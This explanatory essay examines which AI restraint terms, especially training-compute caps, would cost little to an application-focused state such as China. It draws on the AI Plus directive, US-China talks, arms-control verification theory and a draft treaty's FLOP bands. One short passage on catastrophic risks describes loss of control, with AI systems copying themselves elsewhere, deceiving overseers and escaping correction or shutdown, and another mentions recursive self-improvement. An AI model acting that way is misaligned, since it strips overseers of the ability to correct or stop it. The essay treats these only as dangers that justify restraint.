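# Designing AI restraint terms that cost little to a state focused on AI applications

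## States that put AI applications first, and the limits under discussion

Many proposals for an international agreement on artificial intelligence would have governments limit how companies and laboratories build frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Supporters of these proposals expect the most serious dangers to come from later, more capable models. Governments hesitate because the same technology promises economic growth, better public services and military strength, and agreeing to limit AI development may mean giving up some of those gains.

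How much a state would lose under an agreement to restrain AI depends on what it wants AI for. Some states care more about spreading AI through industry and services than about building the most capable model first. The agreement's individual clauses, or restraint terms, determine whether it can restrain the most dangerous AI development while letting such a state keep what it mainly wants. Each term limits a particular activity at some loss to the state, and it may reduce a danger by a lot, a little or not at all.

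### China's AI Plus directive

China is the usual example of an application-focused state, meaning one whose AI policy puts deployment and industrial use ahead of being first to more capable models. The main evidence is a directive that the State Council, China's cabinet, published on August 26, 2025 to implement its "AI Plus" initiative. The initiative pairs AI with sectors such as manufacturing and healthcare, and is modeled on the "Internet Plus" policy of 2015. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Matt Sheehan ranked the directive just below China's 2017 national AI plan and its 2023 regulation on generative AI. Sheehan studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank.

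The directive covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, public well-being, governance and global cooperation. The State Council asks for large scientific models, AI throughout factory design and production, farm robots, connected cars, AI tutors, help with medical diagnosis and AI in city management. In the newsletter Geopolitechs' English translation, the directive's target is for the adoption rate of "new-generation intelligent terminals, agents and other applications" to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. By 2035 China should have fully entered an "intelligent economy and society".

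The targets explicitly include agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps, using tools and needing little human direction. Agents come up again in the passages on services and on work, and the State Council wants companies to sell "Agent-as-a-Service". The translated text does not specify whether the 70% is a share of people, firms or devices, though the commentary in Geopolitechs takes it to be a share of China's people.

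That vagueness may not matter much to Beijing. Sheehan explains that targets in Chinese policy documents of this rank are often too loose to measure and serve mainly as a signal. The leadership announces a priority, then local officials, companies, investors and universities look for ways to act on it, expecting promotion, subsidies or profit. After the 2017 plan, one development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan (about $1.3 billion) into an AI investment fund, and a Beijing police branch bought person-tracking software for its cameras. Sheehan thinks much of this money was wasted, but also that the 2017 campaign sped up the industry.

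The economic motive is strong. *The AI Plus initiative*, an analysis by the China policy research firm Trivium China, connects the directive to a shrinking workforce. About 22% of Chinese citizens were over 60 when Trivium wrote, and forecasts put the share at 32.5% in 2035. The leadership still wants growth to average at least 4.5% a year until then. With fewer workers, most of that growth has to come from higher total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. Xi Jinping calls the policy "new quality productive forces", and in April 2025 he said it should have a more prominent place in the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030). Trivium concluded that productivity would probably remain a strategic priority until at least 2030.

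China faces several obstacles to spreading AI through its economy. Private investment in Chinese AI companies fell from about $25 billion across 974 deals in 2021 to $8.6 billion across 510 deals in 2024, according to figures cited by Sheehan, and many local governments were short of cash. Fitting AI into a factory's workflow is also much harder than giving a restaurant a payment app. Large state-owned firms are supposed to lead adoption, yet in a 2022 survey cited by Trivium China, only 4.5% of their executives thought their company's digital transformation was meeting expectations. Reasons for optimism include the richer coastal cities, which can still pay for experiments, and a population long used to digital platforms. None of this changes what Beijing wants from AI, and slow adoption would probably make its negotiators more protective of whatever supports adoption.

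### How far the label fits

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work, and superintelligence usually means AI far beyond human ability. Neither term appears in the AI Plus directive. Trivium China considered this the document's one glaring omission. Taken at face value, the omission suggests that Beijing is more concerned with acting before demographic pressures worsen than with beating the United States to AGI.

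Some analysts do not take China's public emphasis on AI applications at face value. Sheehan reports a suspicion, raised by Julian Gewirtz among others, that it hides a real focus on AGI. Analysts at the Jamestown Foundation and at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argue that Beijing pursues general intelligence as well as applications. The chief executive of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, names superintelligence as the goal, and the model developer DeepSeek has said openly that it is pursuing AGI. Trivium China adds that several state-backed institutes run projects related to frontier models and that military research on frontier AI is highly likely. It also warns that Chinese policy tends to follow global fashions. When Facebook's founder promoted the metaverse, Chinese governments adopted metaverse policies within the year, and they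 could adopt an AGI policy the same way.

China's silence about AGI is weak evidence by itself, since a government with a secret AGI program would also keep quiet about it. Sheehan makes a better argument. China's money, chips, skilled people and official attention are all scarce, and AI Plus looked set to be the Party's largest effort to direct them. If applications were only a cover, that effort would take scarce resources away from the AGI program it was hiding. Sheehan does not rule out a large hidden program, and his argument is not strong enough to do so.

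The directive is also less focused on applications than its title suggests. A later part calls for work on basic AI theory, new model architectures and more efficient training, and for "ultra-large" computing clusters. A state that only wanted to spread existing models would have little use for some of that. The ambitions of companies such as Alibaba are not the State Council's, but a limit that China accepted would bind those companies, and they would probably lobby against it.

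"Application-focused" is therefore a matter of degree, and the analysis assumes, but does not establish, that the term fits China. The assumption is fairly modest, since it requires only that Beijing would give up some chance of being first to keep AI in widespread use, and it is compatible with a good deal of frontier research. If it is wrong, and Beijing values being first as highly as Washington does, limits on frontier development would burden China about as much as the United States.

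### How developers make and use a model

Every limit under discussion attaches to some stage in the life of a model, so the stages matter.

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers through training, which starts with pretraining, usually the most general stage. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. An algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights to make the right token slightly more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts, programming and a fair amount of reasoning, because these help it predict text.

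Developers track progress with the pretraining loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts. For a text of *T* tokens it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Real text is never that predictable, but on the same text and with the same division into tokens, a lower loss means a stronger base model.

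Pretraining takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, and the training compute of a model is the total FLOP that went into making it. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

with *N* the number of parameters that the model uses for each token and *D* the number of tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text would need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The capability that a developer gets for that amount is not fixed. Better methods raise it over time, and the name for this yield is algorithmic efficiency.

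A pretrained model can continue a text, but it needs post-training to become a useful assistant. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on examples of the behavior they want. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, a grader or an automatic check scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of behavior more likely. Developers can also use distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Much of a model's skill at long practical tasks comes from this later training, which a rule that counted only pretraining would not cover.

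Researchers also do a great deal of experimental work around these runs. They train small models to compare methods, test data and look for mistakes before they commit to an expensive run. Capabilities research compute is computing power used to make models more capable, rather than to serve users or do safety work. AI systems increasingly do some of the research themselves, writing the code for an experiment, running it and interpreting the results.

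Inference is running a finished model to answer requests or carry out tasks. One answer takes very little computation compared with training. By the usual approximation of 2*N* FLOP per token, the 100-billion-parameter model above would use around 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to write a 1,000-token answer. It could write some 30 billion such answers before inference used as much computation as pretraining. This gap is the technical reason to think that a state might give up the largest training runs and still have plenty of AI. A hospital or factory needs inference and perhaps some fine-tuning. It doesn't need to pretrain a frontier model, although it benefits when someone else pretrains a better one.

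An agent is a model that software runs in a loop. The software gives the model a goal and tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model proposes an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats, perhaps hundreds of times. A chatbot that answers one question and an agent that works unattended all night can use the same weights. They differ mostly in the surrounding software and the permissions people grant, so a restriction on agents is largely a rule about use.

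Some developers keep their model weights private and sell access, while others release the weights for anyone to download, run and fine-tune. After an open-weight release, the developer can no longer withdraw the model or see how people use it. China's AI Plus directive encourages the open release of models, so a term restricting open weights would conflict with stated policy.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

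The United States and China have started to discuss the risks of AI. As of early December 2026, they have not announced any limit on its development.

After Presidents Trump and Xi met in May 2026, China announced a dialogue on AI between the two governments but gave no time frame. Washington had issued no similar statement when the think tank CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. In September, the two sides held what China's Commerce Ministry called their first dialogue on AI, as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

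During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), is nearly the same in substance as the American one, but it uses the term "artificial intelligence", whereas the White House announced that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. More importantly, it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, described a summit without major breakthroughs,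 though some experts valued the working-level contacts.

Expectations for November were modest. In a speech on November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent looked forward to exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The newspaper also reported that in September Trump had been reluctant to add new guardrails because he feared losing the American lead. Also on November 10, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters that there had been technical-level talks and that he had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

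Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for coordination against the security risks of AI and for keeping it always under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. The Reuters report, carried by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), lists no further terms. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. It is unclear whether the separate dialogue round due in November took place. The two leaders were next due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

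The military understanding is the closest thing to a restraint so far, and it concerns how AI is used. Both countries could comply with it fully and still train any model they liked. Bessent made much the same point when he argued that it had "nothing to do with competition". This freedom to train models is presumably part of why both leaders could accept the understanding, and it is also why there is no reason to expect the understanding to slow the development of more capable systems.

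US restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to China seriously limit Chinese developers, and Beijing never agreed to them. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again to cover chips in overseas data centers that Chinese firms can rent. Bessent told CNBC that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was the best chip China could buy under license, and that China had ordered few because it was trying to build its own. Any negotiated limit on computing power would start from this unequal position.

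### The limits and the dangers

Four kinds of limit are candidates for an agreement with an application-focused state.

- A cap on training compute would set a maximum number of FLOP for making any one model.
- Limits on capabilities research compute would restrict the experiments through which developers find better methods. A related proposal would set a floor for pretraining loss, so that no one could build a base model that predicts text better than a fixed standard, however little compute it took.
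- Restrictions on AI doing AI research are meant to prevent recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI builds better AI, which then builds better AI faster.
- Limits on autonomous agents would govern how long AI systems may act without a person's approval, and what they may do in that time.

The cap on training compute seems to restrict ordinary applications least, since hospitals and factories do not train frontier models. Limits on agents appear to conflict most directly with AI Plus, because the State Council's targets for it include wide use of agents by 2027. Both impressions need testing, because a cap could limit the quality of every later application, and a narrow rule on agents might spare nearly all commercial agents.

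The dangers that would justify such limits are catastrophic, with harm on a national or global scale. The most general is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals nobody intended and people can no longer correct them or shut them down, perhaps because the systems have copied themselves elsewhere or learned to deceive their overseers. The risk grows with a system's ability to plan and act independently, and with its skill at AI research.

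Large cyberattacks don't require such independence, because a person can direct them. A model that finds and exploits software flaws faster than defenders can repair them could help an attacker disable power grids, hospitals or payment systems. The United States already treats this as a problem with China. In the same CNBC interview, Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models being used for cyberattacks.

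The worry about biological weapons is that a capable model could supply expertise an attacker lacks, by helping to choose or modify a pathogen, plan its production and solve laboratory problems that would otherwise stop the work. A single success could start a pandemic.

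## What makes a limit cheap for such a state

A restraint term is cheap for a state that can do nearly as well with it as without it. Some restraints are not cheap even for a state that puts applications first, and some clauses look cheap mainly because the loss comes years later.

### The parts of the cost

To find the cost of a term, compare the best plan the state could follow without it and the best plan it could follow under it:

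$$\text{cost} = V_{\text{without}} - V_{\text{under}} + I$$

Here *V* is the value of a plan judged by the state's own priorities, and *I* is the burden of inspection. *V* excludes any reduction in the risk of catastrophe, since that is what the agreement is supposed to achieve.

The comparison is between the state's best plans with and without the limit, because states adapt. If a term forbids one use of computing power, companies will move their chips to another, so the state usually loses less than the forbidden use was worth. The loss also depends on what the state could have done without the limit. Under US export controls, a cap on training compute would prevent only the training runs for which China would otherwise have found the chips.

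The loss of value splits into two parts, which gives

$$\text{cost} = P + F + I$$

*P* is the present uses lost, meaning services that shrink or stop when the term takes effect, such as an office agent that now has to wait for a person's approval. *F* is the future upgrades lost, meaning the better models that would have arrived later, with some discount for the delay. A cap on training compute leaves today's services running, so the losses are almost entirely in *F* and *I*. A strict limit on agents would increase *P* immediately.

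American AI rules suggest that a limit on model developers can leave most users alone. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates that bills such as California's SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish safety policies and test their models, add about 1% to the cost of training. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required yearly impact assessments from schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI to make decisions. Alexander expects the Colorado law to do more damage because it discourages small users from adopting AI. The 1% is a rough guess, and a real cap on training would cost developers far more than a testing requirement does.

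The inspection burden *I* includes staff time and interrupted work, but the larger part is usually lost secrecy. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) lists what a foreign monitor might learn while checking a large training cluster: how quickly the state can mobilize computing power, where its bottlenecks lie, which facilities support national security, and how a leading laboratory organizes its work.

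### Three ways for a limit to look cheap

Some limits are easy for a state to accept because they do not bind. A state can sign a cap set well above any training run it plans or can afford, and carry on as before. Such agreements are common. *Information and International Agreements* (2010) describes "shallow" treaties that essentially enshrine the status quo, which states negotiate partly because nobody is likely to violate a promise to do what they would have done anyway.

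A good record of compliance is therefore weak evidence that a treaty achieved much. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, compare this to a school orchestra that rehearses less and still makes few mistakes, perhaps because it has switched to easier music. They measure a treaty's depth by how much it changes what states would otherwise have done. In their model, two states with 100% tariffs agree to equal cuts, and as the cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from complying. The threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

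In that tariff model, depth and temptation rise together. This need not hold for every state and activity, because depth measures how much a state changes its conduct, and a large change can involve little loss of value. A state might halve an activity and hardly miss it. A limit that requires such a cut is useful because it can reduce a danger while giving the state only a weak motive to cheat. For each term, the main question is whether frontier development is such an activity for China.

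Other limits look cheap only because their costs come later. In an invented example, a limit on agents costs a state 3 units of value every year, while a cap on training costs nothing in the first year, 1 unit in the second, 2 in the third and so on. Over four years, the agent limit costs 12 units and the training cap costs 6. Over ten years, they cost 30 and 45. A government focused on its 2027 targets might well prefer the cap and regret that choice by 2035.

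A limit that does not constrain a state at first can also come to do so later. A cap set above what China can reach today would start to constrain it once its own factories made enough good chips. Negotiators would need to estimate the burden over the whole life of the agreement, which for AI means guessing at technology that does not exist yet.

### An example with invented numbers

In an example with invented numbers, two states each have 100 units of computing power. The application-focused state uses 70 for serving users, 20 for frontier research and 10 for everything else, such as fine-tuning models for customers. The frontier-focused state uses 20 for serving users, 65 for frontier research and 15 for everything else.

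Halving research compute would remove 10 units of research from the application-focused state and 32.5 from the frontier-focused one. Cutting the compute for serving users by 10% would remove 7 units from the former and 2 from the latter. Turning units into value takes a further assumption. A simple choice is

$$V = s^{a}\, r^{b}\, o^{c}$$

where *s*, *r* and *o* are the units spent on serving, research and other work, and the exponents equal the shares that the state chose for itself (0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 for the application-focused state). With this formula, which economists call a Cobb-Douglas function, each state's original split is the best possible use of its 100 units. When a term forces one amount down, the state's best response is to divide the remaining units among the other uses in their old proportions.

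Take the application-focused state with its research halved to 10 units. It has 90 units left, and puts 78.75 into serving and 11.25 into other work. Its new value, relative to the old, is

$$\left(\tfrac{78.75}{70}\right)^{0.70}\left(\tfrac{10}{20}\right)^{0.20}\left(\tfrac{11.25}{10}\right)^{0.10} \approx 0.957$$

which is a loss of about 4.3%. The same calculation gives the other results, all before inspection:

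| Term | Loss to the application-focused state | Loss to the frontier-focused state |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute halved | 4.3% | 19.8% |
| Serving compute cut by 10% | 1.1% | 0.1% |

When research is halved, the frontier-focused state loses nearly five times as much as the application-focused state. When serving is cut by 10%, the application-focused state loses more. The application-focused state still loses more from the research cut than from the serving cut, because the research cut is much larger. If research were also cut by 10%, it would lose only about 0.1%. So a state that prefers applications loses very little from small research limits, but it still loses something from large ones.

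The application-focused state loses little largely because it can move compute between uses. If the 10 units taken from research had to stand idle, it would lose 12.9% instead of 4.3%. An agreement can therefore keep the loss down by letting the state use the freed units to serve users.

A limit on applications alone could also defeat its purpose, because the state may move the freed compute into the frontier research that worries people most. In this model, when the application-focused state has to cut serving by 7 units, its best response raises frontier research from 20 units to about 24.7.

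The model is crude in several ways. It treats the benefits of research as immediate, though most come from future upgrades. It also assumes that a state's split of compute reveals what the state wants, but companies choose much of that split, under chip shortages and commercial pressure. The companies' actual figures matter mainly for judging limits on research compute. The model also leaves out whatever each state gains or loses from the other's restraint.

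### When inspection makes a limit too expensive

A term that takes away nothing a state wants can still fail because of problems with inspection. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), offer a theory of when this happens. Almost all military technology is related to civilian technology, yet governments have managed to limit some military technologies but not others. Vaynman and Volpe attribute part of the difference to two properties of the technology.

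Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a restricted use from a permitted one. It is high when the military and civilian versions look different, come from different production processes, appear in different places and take a long time to convert. A battleship and a cargo ship meet all of these conditions. Distinguishability is low in biotechnology, where, in Daley's example, the same fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. When it is low, states need better intelligence or more intrusive inspections to catch a violation.

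Integration is how widely and deeply a technology is used across an economy and armed forces. When it is high, inspectors checking one thing will see many others. Inspectors visiting a civilian drone factory to confirm that it makes no armed drones could also learn about the country's wider capacity to build military drones and trade secrets about drone power systems.

When distinguishability is poor, an agreement needs more inspection, and when integration is high, each inspection does more damage. A state can often accept one of these problems, but with both, the total burden of inspection (*I*) may exceed the agreement's value. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" for arms control.

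The test of the theory covered 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Some changed category over time, so there were 29 episodes in all.

| Distinguishability | Integration | Episodes | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 2 | Agreements with various kinds of monitoring, as with long-range missiles after 1970 |
| Low | Low | 6 | Agreements in three episodes, including intrusive inspections for nuclear technology |
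| High | High | 16 | Agreements that relied on national intelligence or restricted inspections, as with warships; victors imposed three of them on defeated powers |
| Low | High | 5 | No agreement on cyber weapons or recent drones; a ban on biological weapons without verification |

The history of rockets supports the theory well. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. At the time, Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the United States demanded inspections of both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still launched from open pads. American intelligence could now tell them apart, so the United States dropped its demand for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

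Satellites, by contrast, became harder to limit. Early ones had few uses and recognizable purposes, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 needed no verification provisions. Then the United States and the Soviet Union built spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair or sabotage it, and armies and businesses came to depend on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections would disclose too much.

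Nuclear technology shows why a state might accept a limit even when civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. But nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the economy and the army, so a government could admit inspectors without showing them much about its tanks or aircraft.

The two researchers judged that 23 of the 29 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. This tally is less persuasive than the case histories because the same people devised the theory and graded the cases. They also count the absence of any agreement on motor vehicles as strong support, although few governments are likely to have wanted one. The rocket and satellite cases are better evidence because they follow the same two rivals as the technology changed, though relations between the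 rivals changed too.

Vaynman and Volpe predict that efforts to control AI will face insurmountable obstacles. They are extrapolating, because they describe AI as an enabling technology and their test deliberately left out such technologies. Enabling technologies, such as electricity, improve weapons without being weapons themselves.

### The case that superintelligence is different

Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the theory in *The Manhattan Trap* but reach a more hopeful conclusion about one part of AI. Their argument has five steps.

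1. Arms control is most likely to succeed for technology that is easy to distinguish and little integrated, and least likely for the opposite.
2. General-purpose AI has nearly identical military and civilian uses, and both armies and economies will use it widely. Control of AI in general will therefore probably fail.
3. A project to build superintelligence would need the very largest data centers, filled with chips that outsiders can identify as AI chips. That sets it apart from most civilian AI.
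4. No economy or army depends on a system that nobody has built, so superintelligence is not yet integrated.
5. States can limit what inspectors learn by fairly minor efforts, such as keeping the largest training clusters away from the computers that run military AI.

They conclude that controlling superintelligence development is promising, even though controlling AI in general is not. They add that verification need not be perfect, because each side would prefer that nobody build superintelligence. A race would risk war, loss of control over the system and, in a democracy, a dangerous concentration of power at home.

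A game theory example illustrates this preference. If both states hold back, each gets 10. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks the other will hold back with probability *p* should hold back when 10*p* is greater than 2*p* + (1 − *p*), which means when *p* is above 1/9. The threshold is so low because winning alone is worth little in this example. If the lone racer got 9 instead of 2, a state should hold back only if it thought the other was more likely than not to do the same.

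Several writers reply that civil and military AI are inseparable. Vaynman and Volpe were again pessimistic in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. They put the large models behind today's products in the dead zone and call an "IAEA for AI", modeled on the international nuclear inspectorate, fundamentally flawed. Effective checks, they argue, would probably expose algorithms, training data and the ways a state uses them. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) note that one model can draft a legal brief, write a phishing campaign and help design proteins on the same day, with no change in inventory for an inspector to notice. *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a working paper by Dasdan (2025), also lists inseparability among the reasons that AI is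 harder to govern than nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

This reply is very strong against a ban on military AI but weaker against a limit on large training runs, which applies whatever their purpose. The inspector has to tell a large run from a small one and can ignore whether the customer is an army or a bank. Katzke and Futerman therefore have the stronger argument on distinguishability for as long as dangerous models need enormous, visible clusters.

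They are less convincing on integration. Although superintelligence is not part of any economy, the next frontier model soon will be. Nobody knows in advance which training run would produce superintelligence, so a cautious limit would have to be set well below it and would cover models that businesses want. The hardware is also shared. Daley places frontier computing uneasily between missiles in silos and biotechnology. A training cluster is large, uses a lot of power and depends on a narrow chip supply chain, yet it may also serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs.

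On this reading, large-scale training is more like warships than like cyber weapons or nuclear plants. It is fairly distinguishable and highly integrated, and in the past such technologies allowed agreements, provided inspections were limited. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspections and relied on intelligence services to watch the shipyards.

Any of three changes would push frontier development toward the dead zone. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would become harder if developers could spread a training run over many sites, or if better algorithms made the necessary runs much smaller. Daley adds that models can gain new abilities by using more computation at inference, with no new training run to detect.

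Governments can also make different uses of a technology easier to tell apart, as the superpowers did for their own reasons when they made missiles look different from space rockets. A state could make inspections less revealing by training its largest models in separate buildings from those that serve hospitals and ministries. It would lose some efficiency, since it could no longer switch the same chips freely between training and serving. This trade may become more attractive to China over time, because if AI Plus works well, more of the economy will run through the country's data centers and an inspector could learn more from a shared one.

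### The follower's problem

A state that is behind gets many of its upgrades from abroad, but the calculation so far has mostly been based on each state developing its own.

An Astral Codex Ten post describes China's approach to AI as "fast follow". China would spend about ten years catching up in chip production, accept models one to two years behind America's in the meantime, and try to win on applications by getting AI into factories, robots and drones sooner. The lag in models has since shrunk. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed ones.

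Following costs less than leading because the leader pays for the failed experiments, while the follower can read the papers, study the products, distill the leader's models and hire people who know what worked. If an agreement also stops the leader, the follower loses this source of upgrades. Its loss *F* is then larger than its own research budget would suggest. The 4.3% in the invented example does not include this extra loss.

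The size of the lag determines when the loss begins. A follower two years behind could keep improving for about two years after the leader stopped, while one three months behind would reach the same ceiling almost at once. China would probably lose more from a joint freeze now than it would have in 2025, because it has nearly caught up.

In return, the follower gets time to spread existing AI through its economy. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the value of AI to an economy is the quality of its models multiplied by the share of firms that use them well. Quality starts at 1 and the share at 30%, so the value is 0.3. Under a freeze, adoption climbs to 90% over some years and the value reaches 0.9. Without a freeze, adoption climbs just as far but quality also rises by half, so the value reaches 1.35. The value therefore triples under the freeze, though it ends a third lower than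 it would have without one.

Such a state would find the bargain tolerable if adoption is slow and most of the benefit from existing models still lies ahead. China's state-owned firms were struggling with ordinary digital projects in 2022, which suggests that most of the benefit there is still to come. The bargain gets worse if current models are too unreliable for the work China needs done. While the frontier stood still, a country that adopts new technology faster would also gain relative to its rival, and Alexander expects China to be the faster adopter.

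How Beijing weighs all this depends on what it expects later models to do. Alexander argues that Chinese leaders do not really believe in superintelligence, because if they did, they would not accept a lag of a year or two. That was a reasonable inference from the strategy, but it is weakened by a November 2026 essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, which warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. One essay does not settle what the leadership believes. A leadership that took the warning seriously would see more benefit in a joint limit, but would also find it harder to accept being second if the limit failed.

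### Whether light terms are one-sided

If a term burdens China little and the United States a lot, Americans may reasonably ask why they should sign it. Dodge and Hochberg argue that they shouldn't. They think Beijing favors arms control for AI because it is behind in frontier models and hardware and would benefit from slowing everyone else. They also expect Beijing to cheat, while American courts hold American companies to the treaty.

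The arithmetic partly supports them. In the invented example, halving research removes 42.5 units, and the frontier-focused state gives up 32.5 of them. A state that does most of the frontier research will bear most of any serious reduction in it, and a term that avoided this would leave most of the danger in place.

An agreement can leave both governments better off than they would be without it, even if one gives up more, so an unequal burden is not in itself a reason to refuse. The government with the heavier burden can also ask for something in exchange, such as trade concessions or limits on the other side's preferred activities. Such bargaining is difficult because each government has a reason to exaggerate its losses.

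A harder problem is that the leader loses its lead under a common ceiling, because it cannot advance while the follower catches up. No wording of the terms can remove that loss. Daley similarly argues that a state that is behind may welcome even monitoring alone, while a leader that expects a lasting and decisive advantage has no incentive to take part.

The prediction that China would cheat and the claim that the terms would barely hurt it can both be true. A state gains little by breaking a rule that hardly hurts it, but once the leader has stopped, a follower needs much less effort to come first. China could then be tempted by a lead it now treats as out of reach. In the chapter published by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe list conditions under which agreements on AI could survive this temptation. Any secret lead would have to be short and give only a limited advantage.

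The objection depends on how valuable a lead is. If rivals can copy an advance within months and nobody gains lasting power from it, the United States gives up little by letting China catch up. If a lead would be decisive, the United States gives up a great deal, but the dangers that Katzke and Futerman describe are then greatest too, even for the winner. The objection is strongest between these extremes, where a lead brings large and lasting advantages and the race to get it seems survivable. Many officials in Washington probably think they are in that situation, and terms that require China to give up little will not persuade them unless they also get something they value.

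## Caps on training compute

Of the four limits, a cap on training compute seems the most natural to offer an application-focused state, but whether it suits such a state depends on how many FLOP it allows and how much more developers learn to do with that compute over the years.

### Counting the FLOP

The 6 in the rule of thumb, 6 × parameters × training tokens, is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backward through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about 4 more.

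Suppose a company fine-tunes a 70-billion-parameter model on 1 billion tokens of its own manuals and service records. It needs about

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times 10^{9} \approx 4 \times 10^{20}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Training a 32-billion-parameter model from scratch on 1 trillion tokens takes about 450 times as much:

$$6 \times (3.2 \times 10^{10}) \times 10^{12} \approx 2 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

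Many of the largest models use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those parameters. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.78 trillion parameters but uses about 104 billion per token, according to *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an explainer from Tencent's technology news desk (腾讯科技). Each training token therefore took about 6.3 × 10¹¹ FLOP. Moonshot has not disclosed how many tokens it used. K3 would have reached 10²⁵ FLOP at 16 trillion tokens and 10²⁶ at 160 trillion.

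A treaty also needs rules about what to count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a detailed set. It is a draft treaty of November 2025 from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The draft counts any computation that adjusts a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It counts low-precision operations in full, so a developer can't halve its total by switching to 8-bit arithmetic.

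A definition like this leaves some hard cases. A strong model may write the training data for a weaker one, which can add a good deal of capability, but the compute used to generate that data appears not to count. Developers also train the same model in several stages over many months. If each stage counts as a separate run, every stage can stay under the cap while the total exceeds it, so the cap has to apply to all the compute used to train the model.

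An inspector who distrusts a developer's figures can make a second estimate of training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the length of the run. Scher and colleagues use this method to calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at half their top speed, would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

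### A proposed ban above 10²⁴ FLOP

The draft treaty divides training into bands.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance, then approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP, for models that predate the treaty | Ban |

Existing models stay in use, including the 50 to 100 that developers had trained above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download the weights of many of these, so a ban on using them would be unenforceable. The post-training limit is meant to stop people from making them much more capable.

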